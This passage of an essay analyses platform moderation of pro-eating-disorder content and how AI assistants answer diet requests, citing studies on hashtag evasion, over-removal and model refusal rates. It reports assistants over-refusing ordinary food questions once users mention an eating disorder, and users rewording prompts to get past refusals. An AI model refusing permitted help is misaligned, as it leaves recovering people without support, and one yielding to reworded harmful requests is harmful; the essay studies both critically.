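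Lerman and colleagues also found that on both Twitter and Reddit, people posted about sadness and fear and received warmer replies. If this warmth is support, Reddit's strict rules didn't destroy it when the site banned the forums that promoted illness. But the software that scored the emotions couldn't identify the purpose of a reply, and an affectionate reply to a woman who says she hasn't eaten may be encouraging her to continue going without food.

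### What newcomers see

Gerrard describes Instagram's hashtag blocks as ineffective, but she also writes that they were "mostly successful in restricting access" to the material through search. She had to work out a careful method to find some of it. Once she had found it, the platforms kept sending her more, although she posted nothing and followed no other users. When she followed the topic of bulimia on Tumblr, the site automatically promised that "all the best things about bulimia" would appear on her dashboard. The message appeared just beneath an offer of emotional support. Pinterest emailed her suggestions almost every day.

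Gerrard argues that platforms designed hashtag blocks to protect people who are curious but not yet involved. Someone already inside a pro-ana network doesn't search for hashtags, so they never encounter the block. If she is right, it would be fairer to judge the blocks by how many curious people searched, found nothing and lost interest than by whether committed users get past them. Neither Gerrard nor Chancellor and colleagues tried to count those curious people.

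TikTok's block on the SkinnyTok hashtag in 2025 shows how narrow this protection can be. In SkinnyTok videos, young women, many of them visibly emaciated, gave advice on losing weight quickly. Charlyne Buiges, a French eating-disorder nurse, started a petition against the trend, and regulators in France and elsewhere in Europe took up the issue. In early June TikTok said it had blocked search results for the hashtag because it "has become linked to unhealthy weight loss content", according to The Star's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after European regulators raise concerns* (2025). The French digital minister called the block a "first collective victory".

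Khatsenkova reported in *France forces TikTok to ban #SkinnyTok but harmful content still persists* (2025) that #SkinnyTok had been on more than half a million posts before TikTok blocked it. TikTok searches for the hashtag now returned wellness advice, but similar videos were doing well under altered hashtags. Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) described the same thing later that month. A year after the block, the Austrian newspaper Kurier reported in *SkinnyTok* (2026) that the trend was still spreading on social media and that Instagram had put a warning on an influencer's photograph.

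These reports show that the videos remained available, but not how many people watched them before and after the block. A 13-year-old who heard about SkinnyTok at school and searched for it would have been better off in July 2025 than in May. If she was only mildly curious, she might have stopped looking.

But she might not have needed to search. Ella Marouani, a 22-year-old nursing student who has had an eating disorder, told Khatsenkova that SkinnyTok videos turned up in her TikTok recommendations. Young people told Parnell and colleagues much the same. In January 2026, Little (2026) reported in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* that TikTok was still recommending pro-eating-disorder videos to an account belonging to Media Matters, the American campaign group that published her article. This shows that the search block didn't cover the feed, though one account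 isn't enough to tell how common such recommendations are.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how its addictive features could harm users, and called for design changes, according to Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026). The finding concerns features that keep people scrolling, whatever they are watching. If it leads TikTok to change how it recommends videos, it could help newcomers more than blocking a hashtag, because the change would affect people who never search.

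Attempts to ban pro-ana content can also draw attention to it. Casilli found that Google searches for "pro-ana" peaked in France in 2007 and in Britain in 2009, around the time politicians in each country were proposing restrictions. He thinks the peaks reflect public interest in the news. Searches then fell to very low levels in both countries, perhaps because fewer newcomers were looking for the sites, newspapers had lost interest, or people had switched to other search terms.

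### Adding up the harm

Total harm depends on the number of people a block affects and how much it changes things for each of them. Suppose a block keeps *N* newcomers away from the material, each of whom would have suffered harm *h* from it. It also drives *M* committed users somewhere else, where each suffers extra harm *k*. The block reduces total harm when

*N* × *h* > *M* × *k*.

Suppose a block keeps away 300 newcomers who would each have suffered one unit of harm, and displaces 100 committed users. If moving causes each committed user two extra units of harm, the block prevents 300 units and causes 200, so it is worth having. If moving causes each of them four extra units, the block causes 400 and does more harm than good. Every committed user finds another route in both cases, so researchers who studied only those users would conclude that the block had failed.

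Most of the research concerns the right-hand side. *M* is clearly not zero, but it is less certain that *k* is large. The darker posts under Instagram's variants and the closed clusters on the French map both suggest that displaced users end up in more harmful communities, but milder users dropping out could also explain both results. For some people *k* may even be negative, because a forum that is harder to find and has fewer members may be easier to leave.

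The experiments on exposure give some evidence about *h*, but nobody has measured *N*. A platform could measure it by introducing a block in some regions before others, or for some new accounts but not others, and counting how much of the material people saw. TikTok and Instagram routinely test other changes this way.

The evidence so far gives little reason to think that blocking words stops people who are already committed, and only weak reason to think it makes them worse. It probably helps some newcomers a little. Blocking searches while the feed keeps showing the same videos is the least promising approach, and the one platforms have tried most often.

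### From hashtags to prompts

Rewording a request after an assistant declines it is something like respelling a blocked hashtag, because the user still wants the same thing. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2023 test of now outdated chatbots, rewording of this kind nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers.

Misspelling can get a term past a hashtag filter, which compares letters, but an assistant interprets meaning and can still recognise a misspelled request for a starvation diet. Gerrard's users who posted without hashtags are a closer parallel. They left out the detail that would have identified them, and a person can do the same with an assistant by not mentioning her illness or by giving another reason for the request. How well the assistant responds then depends on whether it can recognise illness from the rest of what she writes.

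An assistant has one advantage over a search filter, which is that it can see the earlier messages in a conversation. A filter treats each search separately, even when someone tries five spellings in a row. If a user asks for the same tiny meals in several different ways, the assistant can notice a pattern that it couldn't have seen in any single request. It loses this advantage when the user opens a new chat or goes to another company's assistant.

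Respelling a hashtag is also a group effort, because a new spelling is useless until other members adopt it. Evading Instagram may therefore have given the group more in common. A person can reword a prompt alone, which makes evasion easier but gives her no group to belong to. Refusing her doesn't break up a community, so Casilli's warning that bans put people beyond the reach of doctors and charities doesn't carry over directly. The nearest equivalent is that a refused user might look for a pro-ana forum and find a community she would otherwise never have joined. Nobody seems to know how often this happens.

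Refusing also differs from blocking because the material hasn't been made yet. When TikTok hid the SkinnyTok results, the videos already existed and could turn up elsewhere. A user who is refused a meal plan can still find a general starvation diet on a website, but she will have to adapt it herself. Refusing therefore prevents some of the harm of a made-to-order plan instead of moving it, unless another assistant will write the plan.

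AI assistants can also repeat the platforms' mistake with the feed. An assistant could refuse every request for an extreme diet and still suggest cutting calories to someone who had only asked what to cook, or bring up her weight because she mentioned it last month. A newcomer is more likely to encounter harmful advice this way than by asking for a starvation plan. A company that tests only whether its assistant refuses dangerous requests would miss these unprompted suggestions, much as a company that counts blocked hashtags misses what its feed recommends.

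Evasion also affects the earlier calculation of when to refuse, which assumed that a refusal always prevents the harm. Let *s* be the share of ill users who get an equivalent plan elsewhere after a refusal, and *t* the share of healthy users who do. With *p* again the chance that the user is ill, *H* the harm of the plan to someone who is ill and *C* a healthy person's loss from going without it, refusing does more good than harm when

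(1 − *s*) × *p* × *H* > (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If ill and healthy people are equally likely to find the plan elsewhere, *s* equals *t* and the two terms cancel, so the threshold stays at about 2% when *H* is 50 times *C*. Refusal then prevents less harm, but it also burdens healthy people less, since they too can find the plan elsewhere.

Evasion weakens the case for refusing only to the extent that ill people try harder than healthy people to find the plan elsewhere. They probably do, because the illness makes the plan matter more to them. If 80% of ill users and 50% of healthy ones find an equivalent plan, the threshold rises to about 5%. If 80% of ill users find one and no healthy user looks, it rises to about 9%. Both thresholds are still low for a request that combines extreme restriction with secrecy, but they would be too low if the search itself did damage, for instance by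 leading an ill user to a forum where people praise her for starving.

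## What blocking costs people who are recovering

Counting the newcomers kept away and the committed users driven elsewhere leaves out people who write about an eating disorder while they are trying to get over it. Platforms sometimes delete their posts because they resemble banned content, a mistake called over-removal. Suppose a block costs *R* of these people their posts, and each suffers harm *c*. The block then reduces total harm only when

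*N* × *h* > *M* × *k* + *R* × *c*.

There is no good estimate of *R*, and most of what researchers know about *c* comes from talking to people whose posts have gone.

### Losing a diary, a community and a voice

Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020), in *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, interviewed 20 adults with past or current eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities to moderation. Some were recovering, some were relapsing, and others had grown used to living with the illness. They were aged 18 to 57, and 17 were women. They didn't need a diagnosis to take part. The researchers found 12 of them through Craigslist and most of the rest through Reddit and an online support community. They had also spent two years reading posts about mental illness on Instagram, Reddit and Tumblr.

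Dani, aged 20 (all names are pseudonyms), kept a Tumblr blog about how she saw her body. She gave no tips and avoided features that would help strangers find her. About a year in, an anonymous user told her to delete a post without saying which one, and shortly afterwards Tumblr closed the account. She appealed but never got an explanation. Grace was posting on Instagram about trying to regain weight when the company removed a selfie because she looked too thin. She said it left her feeling "unworthy to be seen". Grace was the only participant who got an account back, and she had to delete every post that broke the rules. Not every removal was a mistake, since Christy, for example, had been posting thinspiration.

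Most participants had kept no copies of what they posted. Andrea, who compared her posts to a diary, had reread them early in her recovery and noticed that she was having far fewer obsessive thoughts about weighing herself. Removing a record like that takes away evidence that someone is getting better. Feuston and colleagues suggest that platforms return removed material to its author, or archive it while they decide. Platforms could prevent this loss in either way and still keep harmful posts out of public view.

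A community is harder to give back. Dani said she became depressed after losing touch with a few people on Tumblr who used to tell her she wasn't alone. When Reddit banned its pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018, Andrea lost posts she used to read on hard days, including advice on what to do when she felt she couldn't eat. Feuston and colleagues also write that moderation led some people to purge, but the post they quote, from a former forum member who had been trying to recover, describes an urge to purge and doesn't say she acted on it.

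Participants also felt less free to speak. Dani now mostly reads without posting because she worries that someone will find a reason to make her "disappear". In a newer forum, Andrea wanted to post about not being small enough but decided she couldn't. Marie lost her account of almost ten years on MyFitnessPal, a calorie-tracking app, and the company gave her a helpline number, which she took to mean "Now please go away". A helpline can help someone who wants treatment, but Marie wasn't looking for it.

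Some of this evidence can also support moderation. Christy stopped posting thinspiration and now saves it privately, and Sasha, whose Instagram account was banned, posts milder material on her new one. Feuston and colleagues count these changes as self-censorship, but the changes also mean fewer people come across the worst posts. Reddit "quarantined" a forum that Morgan runs, so visitors see a warning first and the forum no longer appears in search results. Hundreds of people had been joining every few weeks; after the quarantine, almost nobody did. Morgan described this as a loss, but it is also a rare first-hand report of a block keeping newcomers out.

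Interviews like these can show that a kind of harm happens and how it comes about, but not how common it is. Feuston and colleagues recruited only people who had lost content, and people who were relieved to lose an account, or barely noticed, had less reason to volunteer. The interviews also can't show how Dani would have felt that year if Tumblr had left her alone, or whether her blog had upset any of its readers. One Tumblr user in the study worried that her posts would "mess up some other kid".

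### Why recovery posts get caught

A photograph of a very thin woman can look the same whether she is gaining or losing weight. Meta's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle* describes two posts that the company referred to the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. In one caption, the writer said they had never had an eating disorder but that people commented on their apparent low weight. Meta took down one post and a photograph from the other, then decided that both removals were errors and restored the content. Its rules let users share their experiences but also ban promoting eating disorders "unintentionally", so a recovering patient's post can be removed even if she meant well.

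Recovery posts also share words with pro-ana posts on Flickr and TikTok, as they do on Tumblr. Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues (2012), in *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing*, studied 491 Flickr users and found that people promoting recovery described their pictures in much the same words as people promoting anorexia. On TikTok, about a quarter of the videos that Griffiths and colleagues identified in the feeds of 42 patients carried both recovery tags and pro-eating-disorder tags.

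The same person may also use both pro-eating-disorder and recovery material. According to *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, a review mostly about violent extremism, 41% of the adolescent patients in the 2006 survey described earlier had visited recovery sites, and 25% had visited both kinds. Those who had visited both made up about 70% of the patients who had used pro-eating-disorder sites. Many patients want both to recover and to stay ill, and one of them could post a thinspiration picture on Monday and a photograph of a difficult meal on Thursday. If a platform closes her account because of the thinspiration picture, it also deletes the photograph of the meal.

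Software makes these mistakes in large numbers. Chancellor, Lin and De Choudhury (2016) studied more than 30,000 pro-eating-disorder posts that had disappeared from Instagram and trained a model to tell them apart from posts that had stayed up. *Potential benefits and limitations of machine learning*, a review of work on eating disorders, gives the model's accuracy as 69%. A later model that examined both text and images on Tumblr reached 89%.

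Even at 89% accuracy, a filter would wrongly remove many posts if most posts about eating disorders are harmless. *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery* (Branley and Covey, 2017) found that posts opposing pro-ana or supporting recovery outnumbered extreme pro-ana posts on Twitter and Tumblr. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 posts promote an eating disorder, and a filter classifies 89% of each kind correctly. It would remove 178 of the harmful posts and 88 of the other 800, so a third of its removals would be mistakes. At 69% accuracy, almost two thirds would be. Companies can reduce these errors by having people review flagged posts, but a model trained on past removals will also learn to repeat past mistakes, such as deleting Grace's selfie.

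*The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, another review, reports that the posts that disappeared from Instagram were also associated with a higher risk of self-harm and suicide. Chancellor and her co-authors could not tell whether Instagram or a post's author had deleted it. If Instagram deleted most of them, it was probably removing the posts most dangerous to readers, but it was also cutting off the authors who most needed someone to notice them.

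Moderators can end up treating people who mention their illness more strictly than people who don't. Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, interviewed 12 Australian professionals, mostly researchers and specialists in body image and eating disorders. One had reported a TikTok account on which a severely underweight person had spent years filming her body while commenters asked for diet tips. TikTok left it up because she never mentioned eating disorders. Feuston and colleagues similarly complain that platforms accept posts about intermittent fasting from people who present themselves as healthy, but may remove similar posts from someone who says she is ill.

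### What people learn in recovery spaces

Keeping recovery spaces open can also do harm, because some of what people find there makes them worse. Griffiths and colleagues collected the top 25 TikTok posts under each of ten recovery hashtags in June 2025. Of these 250 posts, 58.4% encouraged recovery in some way and 50% contained something likely to reinforce an eating disorder, such as portion sizes, before-and-after pictures or a romantic account of starving. At least 21 posts did both, since the percentages add up to more than 100. The 50% figure is rough, because one researcher led the coding and the method isn't designed to measure how common something is.

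Griffiths and colleagues found that neither the number of recovery videos the 42 patients received nor the number of pro-eating-disorder videos was significantly linked to how severe their symptoms were. With so few patients, the study could have missed a weak or moderate relationship in either direction.

*The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content* (Khatwa, Rees and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of people aged 11 to 25 with experience of eating disorders or disordered eating, and explains how well-meant posts can do harm. One young woman had watched videos of people trying to show that they could eat and recover, but said she "just focused on the food and compared myself". Some young people saw someone thinner and concluded that they weren't ill enough themselves to deserve help. In one study of 12 women who ran recovery accounts on Instagram, half felt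 the accounts had been a problem for their own recovery.

The same review supports Feuston and colleagues about loneliness. In 11 of the 13 studies, young people described feeling isolated or misunderstood offline and finding company online. But in one small study, people who had left pro-eating-disorder sites thought the sites could keep their users isolated. Someone who has just lost a forum may therefore overstate how much it helped her, though those who left by choice may also have been the ones the sites helped least.

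*Users’ perceptions of how an unmoderated eating disorder community may benefit or harm their recovery* reports similar answers from a survey of 29 people who used Tumblr's recovery community. They described acceptance and encouragement, but also competition and comparison.

It is unclear whether people recover sooner because of these places. *Recovery amid pro-anorexia* (Chancellor, Mitra and De Choudhury, 2016) followed more than 10,000 Tumblr users who said they had anorexia, through 68 million posts, and estimated that only half would show signs of recovery after four years. The study inferred recovery from what people posted and had no comparable group of patients who stayed off Tumblr, so the figure can't show whether the site helped or delayed anyone. A smaller project, Georgia Tech's *ed stories*, looked at 12,000 posts from 17 Tumblr blogs and found that breaks from posting often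 came at turning points in recovery. This may mean that time away helps, or that people post less once they have other things to do. Either way, people chose these breaks, which makes them different from bans.

Contact between pro-anorexia users and recovery supporters can also backfire. On Flickr, 61% of pro-anorexia users who received no comments from recovery supporters eventually stopped posting pro-anorexia pictures, compared with 46% of those who received them. Yom-Tov and colleagues concluded that the comments entrenched people. The most committed users may have attracted more comments, but the result is still evidence against assuming that mixing ill people with recovering ones helps those who are ill.

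People who have been ill disagree about what platforms should do. Shrestha and colleagues also ran focus groups with 18 Australians who had recovered or were no longer actively ill. Several wanted platforms to ban posts that give weights or calorie limits, and one complained that people promoting weight loss had taken over recovery hashtags. Another said warnings on posts "don't do anything". But Rose, whom Feuston and colleagues interviewed, said such warnings let her use Twitter safely while recovering. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference, because Shrestha and colleagues found participants through a national eating disorder charity and excluded anyone with an active disorder, whereas Feuston and colleagues looked for people who had lost content.

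Eating disorder organisations tend to favour strict rules too. In a submission that the Oversight Board (2025) published, Australian organisations listed kinds of post that platforms should remove rather than count as recovery content, and gave their own channels as good examples. A charity with trained staff can meet that standard more easily than a patient writing about a bad day.

Winecoff and Klyman call the problem a "double bind" because platforms have to keep up with people who evade the rules without suppressing people who are recovering. Removing fewer posts in recovery spaces would spare people like Grace but expose others to portion sizes and comparisons. There is too little evidence to say whether the benefit or the harm would be greater overall, but the existing evidence favours targeting those details over deleting whole accounts.

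### Turning someone away after she discloses

An AI assistant makes the equivalent mistake when it refuses an ordinary question because the person asking has mentioned an eating disorder. Suppose a 19-year-old writes that she is recovering from bulimia and that her friends are having pizza on Friday. She hasn't eaten pizza for two years and asks how to get through the evening. The assistant replies that it can't discuss food with someone who has an eating disorder and gives her a helpline number.

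No study described here followed users after an assistant turned them away like this, so we can only infer what happens to her next. How often assistants turn users away is a separate question.

When an assistant blocks a request from someone who is recovering, she first loses help with a food she is afraid of. The assistant could have suggested that she tell one friend beforehand, or plan something to do after the meal, when she might want to purge. By the time she gets through to a helpline, she may have cancelled the meal.

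She may also lose help with finding the words to tell someone. If the conversation had continued, she might have asked how to explain to her mother why Friday frightened her. Relatives and friends often get patients into treatment, so a short message to her mother could help her more than anything the assistant says about pizza.

The most lasting harm of a refusal may be that it discourages her from mentioning the illness again. Dani and Andrea both held back after moderation, and she could easily do the same. Next time she might leave out the bulimia and ask only how many calories are in a slice of pizza. The assistant would probably tell her, because it would have no sign that anything was wrong. Like TikTok in the case of the underweight woman, it would then be stricter with people who name their illness than with people who don't. A person with an eating disorder is often used to hiding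 it, and an assistant shouldn't give her another reason to.

The earlier formula for refusal also gives a different result here. *H*, the harm an answer would do to someone who is ill, was large for a starvation diet. If a good answer would help the ill person eat, *H* is negative, and no degree of certainty that she is ill can justify refusal. Her disclosure is a reason to answer more carefully.

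Losing one answer from an assistant matters less than losing a community. A woman who is refused can ask again in a minute, whereas Dani waited for a reply from Tumblr that never came. But when Reddit closed its forums, former members could find each other and complain. A woman refused by an assistant has no such group, and she may blame herself for bringing up her illness. The ten-day field study of a chatbot for eating disorders gives some indirect support for the idea that she loses something, because its users valued being able to talk without judgement.

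TikTok can only keep or remove a recovery video that shows portion sizes, but an assistant can talk with a woman in recovery about having pizza on Friday without giving calories or comparing her with anyone. She may still start to rely on the assistant for permission to eat. If she comes back before every meal, the assistant would do better to talk about why she needs permission than to keep granting it.

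## Can an assistant recognise illness from a request?

The woman who asked about pizza told the assistant she was recovering from bulimia. Many people with an eating disorder would leave that out, because they hide the illness or don't know they have it. The assistant then has to judge from the rest of the message. AI models identify eating disorders well when someone describes a patient and asks what is wrong, but do much worse when a person with the same illness just asks for help with a diet.

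### Identifying the illness in a written case

Researchers often test clinicians with vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. For *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition*, Linardon and Messer (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 a vignette about a restrictive eating disorder, varying whether the patient's weight was low, average or higher. A later review, Linardon's *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (2026), reports that ChatGPT recognised an eating disorder in 90% to 100% of its answers and always recommended specialist treatment. Clinicians in earlier research had recognised the disorder in 16% to 47% of theirs. Claude and Gemini models did about as well as ChatGPT.

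ChatGPT also identified binge eating disorder every time in a second vignette, while only 59% of members of the public had recognised it. But the researchers used just two vignettes and put each one to the model repeatedly. A score of 100% therefore means the model kept giving the right answer about one invented patient, which is much easier than being right about a hundred different people.

A vignette also gathers the important facts into one paragraph, and the question after it implies there is a problem to find. Someone who wants a diet has no reason to gather those facts or hint at a problem.

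McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 vignettes, half describing obvious anorexia and half a vaguer version, and asked ten models for a single diagnosis of each. The models diagnosed anorexia in almost all the clear cases but only 24% of the vague ones. The lower figure isn't an error rate, because some vague cases may not have been anorexia. In one, the patient denied being preoccupied with food or weight and had recently been through something stressful, so depression was a reasonable answer.

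### When the user names the illness

Pucci and colleagues sent their 11,712 prompts, which vary what users reveal and what they ask for, to three small models from 2024 that anyone can download: Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. A program then sorted the replies into full refusals, partial refusals and no refusal. One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, judged whether each of 268 replies was safe.

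Some of the risky requests asked for a day's meals under a very low calorie limit. The others asked whether the user could eat something inedible, such as chalk, which some people with severe eating disorders do. Each cell in the table gives the results for Qwen, Gemma and Llama, in that order.

| Context | Request | Full refusals, as the program counted them | Replies the clinician judged unsafe |
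|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0%, 5%, 0% | 1 of 23, 7 of 23, 7 of 23 |
| Ordinary | Risky | 0%, 2%, 16% | 15 of 21, 15 of 21, 15 of 21 |
| Mentions an eating disorder | Ordinary | 46%, 94%, 46% | 21 of 23, 0 of 23, 10 of 23 |
| Mentions an eating disorder | Risky | 70%, 83%, 97% | 15 of 22, 0 of 22, 9 of 23 |

Mentioning a disorder made a large difference to whether the models refused. When a prompt mentioned one but the question was ordinary, such as whether the user could eat butter, the models fully refused 46% to 94% of the time. When the request was risky but the prompt mentioned no disorder, 84% to 100% of replies contained no refusal at all.

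Judging by the templates in the paper's appendix, only about 24 of the 264 prompts behind that second result asked for a diet. The rest asked about eating things like sand and paper, and the program didn't count "No, you shouldn't eat that" as a refusal. The result therefore doesn't show that the models will write a starvation diet for almost anyone who leaves out the diagnosis.

Qwen refused nothing in this group, so it must have answered all 24 requests for a diet. Gemma fully refused only 5 of the 264 prompts, so it answered at least 19 of the diet requests with something the person could act on, perhaps with a warning. Llama refused 41 prompts, which could include all 24 diet requests, so we can't tell whether it answered any of them.

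Qwen refused only 4% of requests for meal suggestions or plans, although about 95% of those requests mentioned an eating disorder. By the program's count, it was far more likely to refuse when users asked whether they could eat a particular food.

The clinician judged all 60 full refusals in the sample safe. Pucci and colleagues write that 44.7% of all replies were safe, but their own counts show that this figure covers only the 208 replies that gave advice. With the refusals included, 153 of 268 replies (57%) were safe.

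A refusal can be safe in this sense and still be a bad answer. Gemma got a perfect record with users who mentioned an eating disorder and asked something ordinary by refusing to answer any of them. A user trying to eat butter for the first time in a year would have got no help. The specialists whom Pucci and colleagues consulted similarly warned that pointing people to a factsheet may not be enough, especially if they are isolated.

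The clinician also judged 15 of the 69 replies to ordinary prompts unsafe, often because they sorted foods into healthy and less healthy or stressed portion control. Pucci and colleagues call such language "food noise", after the intrusive thoughts about food that it might encourage, and found it in most replies to ordinary prompts by counting keywords. But their keywords include carrots, spinach and eggs, so almost any dinner suggestion would contain one. The clinician's judgement is therefore better evidence here than the keyword count.

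The refusal rates are also less certain than they look. When the prompt mentioned a disorder, the program counted full refusals in 46% of Qwen's replies to ordinary requests and 70% of its replies to risky ones. But people who read 45 of those replies for the clinician's sample found none. For Llama's replies to risky requests that mentioned a disorder, the program counted 97% as full refusals, while people counted 13 of 23, or 57%. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap for Qwen, so either the sample was unusual or the program mislabelled many replies. Pucci and colleagues report that the program was 99.6% accurate, but they apparently measured this on the same replies they had used to write its rules.

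### Real questions and newer models

People who post on eating disorder forums rarely state a diagnosis, but their questions are full of hints, such as slang, guilt about a meal or a fear of gaining weight. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from a forum they describe as a pro-anorexia community to three newer open models (GLM-5.2, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B). They sent each question by itself and again with 16 invented user profiles, which varied in race, gender and body size. About 70% of the profiles also mentioned an eating disorder.

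Claude then graded the replies for seven kinds of harm. High-risk replies were about twice as common when a model saw only the question. When a profile mentioned an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models could therefore give safer answers, but often didn't unless the illness was stated explicitly.

Unlike the 2024 models, these models refused outright only 0.04% of the time. They did best at not helping users hide their symptoms, and worst on general diet advice and at not encouraging disordered behaviour. This makes sense because a request for help hiding symptoms is easier to recognise as a sign of illness than an ordinary-looking question about losing weight. GLM-5.2 is about 25 times as large as Gemma-4-31B but scored only three points higher when given a profile.

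Every question in the study came from an eating disorder forum, so a model that treated everyone as ill would have scored very well. The study therefore doesn't show whether models can tell ill people from healthy dieters. Testing that would also require similar questions from healthy dieters and a count of how often the models became needlessly cautious.

One clinician checked Claude's grades for 90 replies and agreed with 74% of them. Claude was more lenient than the clinician in 18% of cases and stricter in 7%, so the replies may have been somewhat riskier than the scores suggest. But the clinician saw the replies without the questions, which makes it hard to judge whether a model had missed a hint.

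Tests of commercial assistants have had similar results. In May 2026 Mpathic, a Seattle company that helps AI developers test their models, published results for conversations about suicide, eating disorders and misinformation. Clinicians wrote the multi-message conversations, and other trained clinicians scored the replies. GeekWire reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all did worst on eating disorders. Claude gave the fewest harmful replies. GPT-5.2 offered support well but was the most likely to give harmful information, so a warm tone doesn't show that a model has detected the danger.

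Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that AI models tested by Mpathic missed many of the subtler signs of illness that users presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. Mpathic sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial reason to find problems. The developers have since replaced these models, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of the newest ones.

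In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had four models reply to 3,634 posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit. Clinical reviewers found that some replies reinforced disordered behaviour, and others ignored the poster's distress or gave health advice too general for the person asking. The posts predate the pandemic, so some of the models may have been trained on them, which makes the failures more striking.

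### Who gets missed

Clinicians often overlook eating disorders in men and in people with larger bodies, and assistants may repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared replies to user profiles that differed in only one detail. Replies to users with a low body mass index scored about 15 points higher for safety than replies to users with a high one, and for Qwen the gap was 25 points. Women got safer replies than men, and White users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but those gaps were generally under five points.

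Part of the gap for body size is probably justified. The low-weight profiles described people who were severely underweight and wanted to lose more, and a model should be especially careful with them. But the high-weight profiles imitated the same pro-eating-disorder community, and the other details were identical. Since many people with anorexia aren't underweight, an assistant that is less careful when a user reports a high weight will miss a lot of people who need help.

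This seems to conflict with the vignette study, where ChatGPT recognised the restrictive disorder at every weight. One explanation is that a model may recognise the disorder in a larger person and still help with a diet, because it treats weight loss as good for anyone that size. Linardon and Messer asked for a diagnosis, while Wang and colleagues graded advice, and a model that diagnoses well may not give good advice.

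The gender results conflict more directly. In the vague vignettes, models diagnosed anorexia in 30% of the men and 17% of the women, the reverse of the stereotype. They diagnosed it in 46% of Asian patients, 25% of White patients, 16% of Black patients and 7% of Latino patients, although the symptom descriptions were identical. Models were much more likely to diagnose depression in Black and Latino patients. Among Latino patients, however, they diagnosed anorexia more often in women (99 of 720 answers) than in men (7 of 720).

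McCalla and colleagues used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made them choose a single diagnosis, which a real conversation wouldn't require, so the exact percentages may not apply to current assistants. The two studies show that a developer can't correct the bias by assuming it always favours thin White women. The developer would have to change one detail at a time in its own tests and see how the results change.

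An assistant may also respond differently to less familiar diagnoses. Pucci and colleagues found that Llama fully refused 82% of prompts that mentioned "anorexia nervosa", 73% that mentioned "anorexia" and 41% that mentioned binge eating disorder. The first two terms name the same illness, so the model was reacting partly to the wording. A lower refusal rate isn't always worse, because someone with binge eating disorder who asks whether she can have chocolate may need an answer. But if she asks for a very restrictive diet, the assistant should be as cautious as it would be with someone with anorexia, since strict dieting can set off more bingeing.

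Assistants can also recommend too little food for larger teenagers when nothing in the request suggests an eating disorder. HealthDay's *AI-Generated Meal Plans for Dieting Teens Could Be Harmful, Study Warns* describes a test in which researchers asked five free assistants for meal plans for four invented 15-year-olds who were overweight or obese. The plans provided less energy and fewer key nutrients than a dietitian's. Burton reports in *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* that teenagers didn't write the prompts, and that one researcher who works with teenagers says they often check a chatbot's advice against other sources.

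### What a calorie limit reveals

The clinician's comments in Pucci and colleagues' study suggest that models may respond to a calorie figure rather than to the danger behind it. A calorie figure is a poor guide to danger, since England's National Health Service prescribes diets of about 800 calories a day to some people with type 2 diabetes, which is below the limit in the study's risky prompts.

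Those patients live for about 12 weeks on soups and shakes that contain the necessary vitamins and minerals. Clinicians monitor them and adjust their medicines, and the programme excludes people with an active eating disorder. Eating the same number of calories without these precautions could be dangerous. A user who mentions the figure may be a patient following her doctor's advice, but such a patient is unlikely to need an assistant to write the diet, because the clinic has already supplied it.

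An amount that looks normal can also be misleading, because it may be far too little for a teenage rower or for someone regaining weight after anorexia.

To see how much a request reveals, suppose 10,000 people use an assistant and 300 of them have an eating disorder. In a given month, 20% of those with an eating disorder and 1% of the others ask for a very restrictive eating plan. 10% of the ill people and 0.05% of the others ask for a restrictive plan that they can keep secret from their family. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

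| Request | Ill people who send it | Well people who send it | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very restrictive plan | 60 | 97 | 38% |
| A very restrictive plan, kept secret from family | 30 | about 5 | 86% |

The restrictive request is 20 times as common among ill people as among well people, yet most people who send it are well because well people far outnumber ill people. Of the 35 who also ask for secrecy, 86% are ill, but about five are healthy.

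Before a user makes a request, the odds that they are ill are 3 to 97. A request that is 20 times as common among ill users as among other users raises those odds to 60 to 97, and one that is 200 times as common raises them to 600 to 97. Even a rare request can be informative, because only the ratio between the two groups affects the odds.

But most ill users don't show these rare signs. In this example, 270 of the 300 ill users never ask for a secret plan, and 240 never ask for a very restrictive one. An assistant that relied on secrecy would usually be right when it suspected illness, but it would overlook nine out of ten ill users.

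### How certain an assistant needs to be

Neither 38% nor 86% would justify telling a user that she has an eating disorder, but an assistant deciding only whether to write a plan can act on much weaker evidence. By the earlier formula, it should decline when *p*, the chance that the user is ill, is above *C* / (*H* + *C*), where *H* is the harm of helping someone who is ill and *C* is what a well person loses if refused.

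If the harm is again 50 times the loss, the threshold is about 2%, far below the 38% chance of illness. The assistant should decline even if the invented rates are badly wrong. Suppose men are less likely to be ill, with 100 cases in every 10,000 male users instead of 300. About 17% of the men who asked for a very restrictive plan would then be ill, still well over the threshold. An assistant therefore doesn't need to guess a user's gender or race, and risk being wrong, before it declines a request like this.

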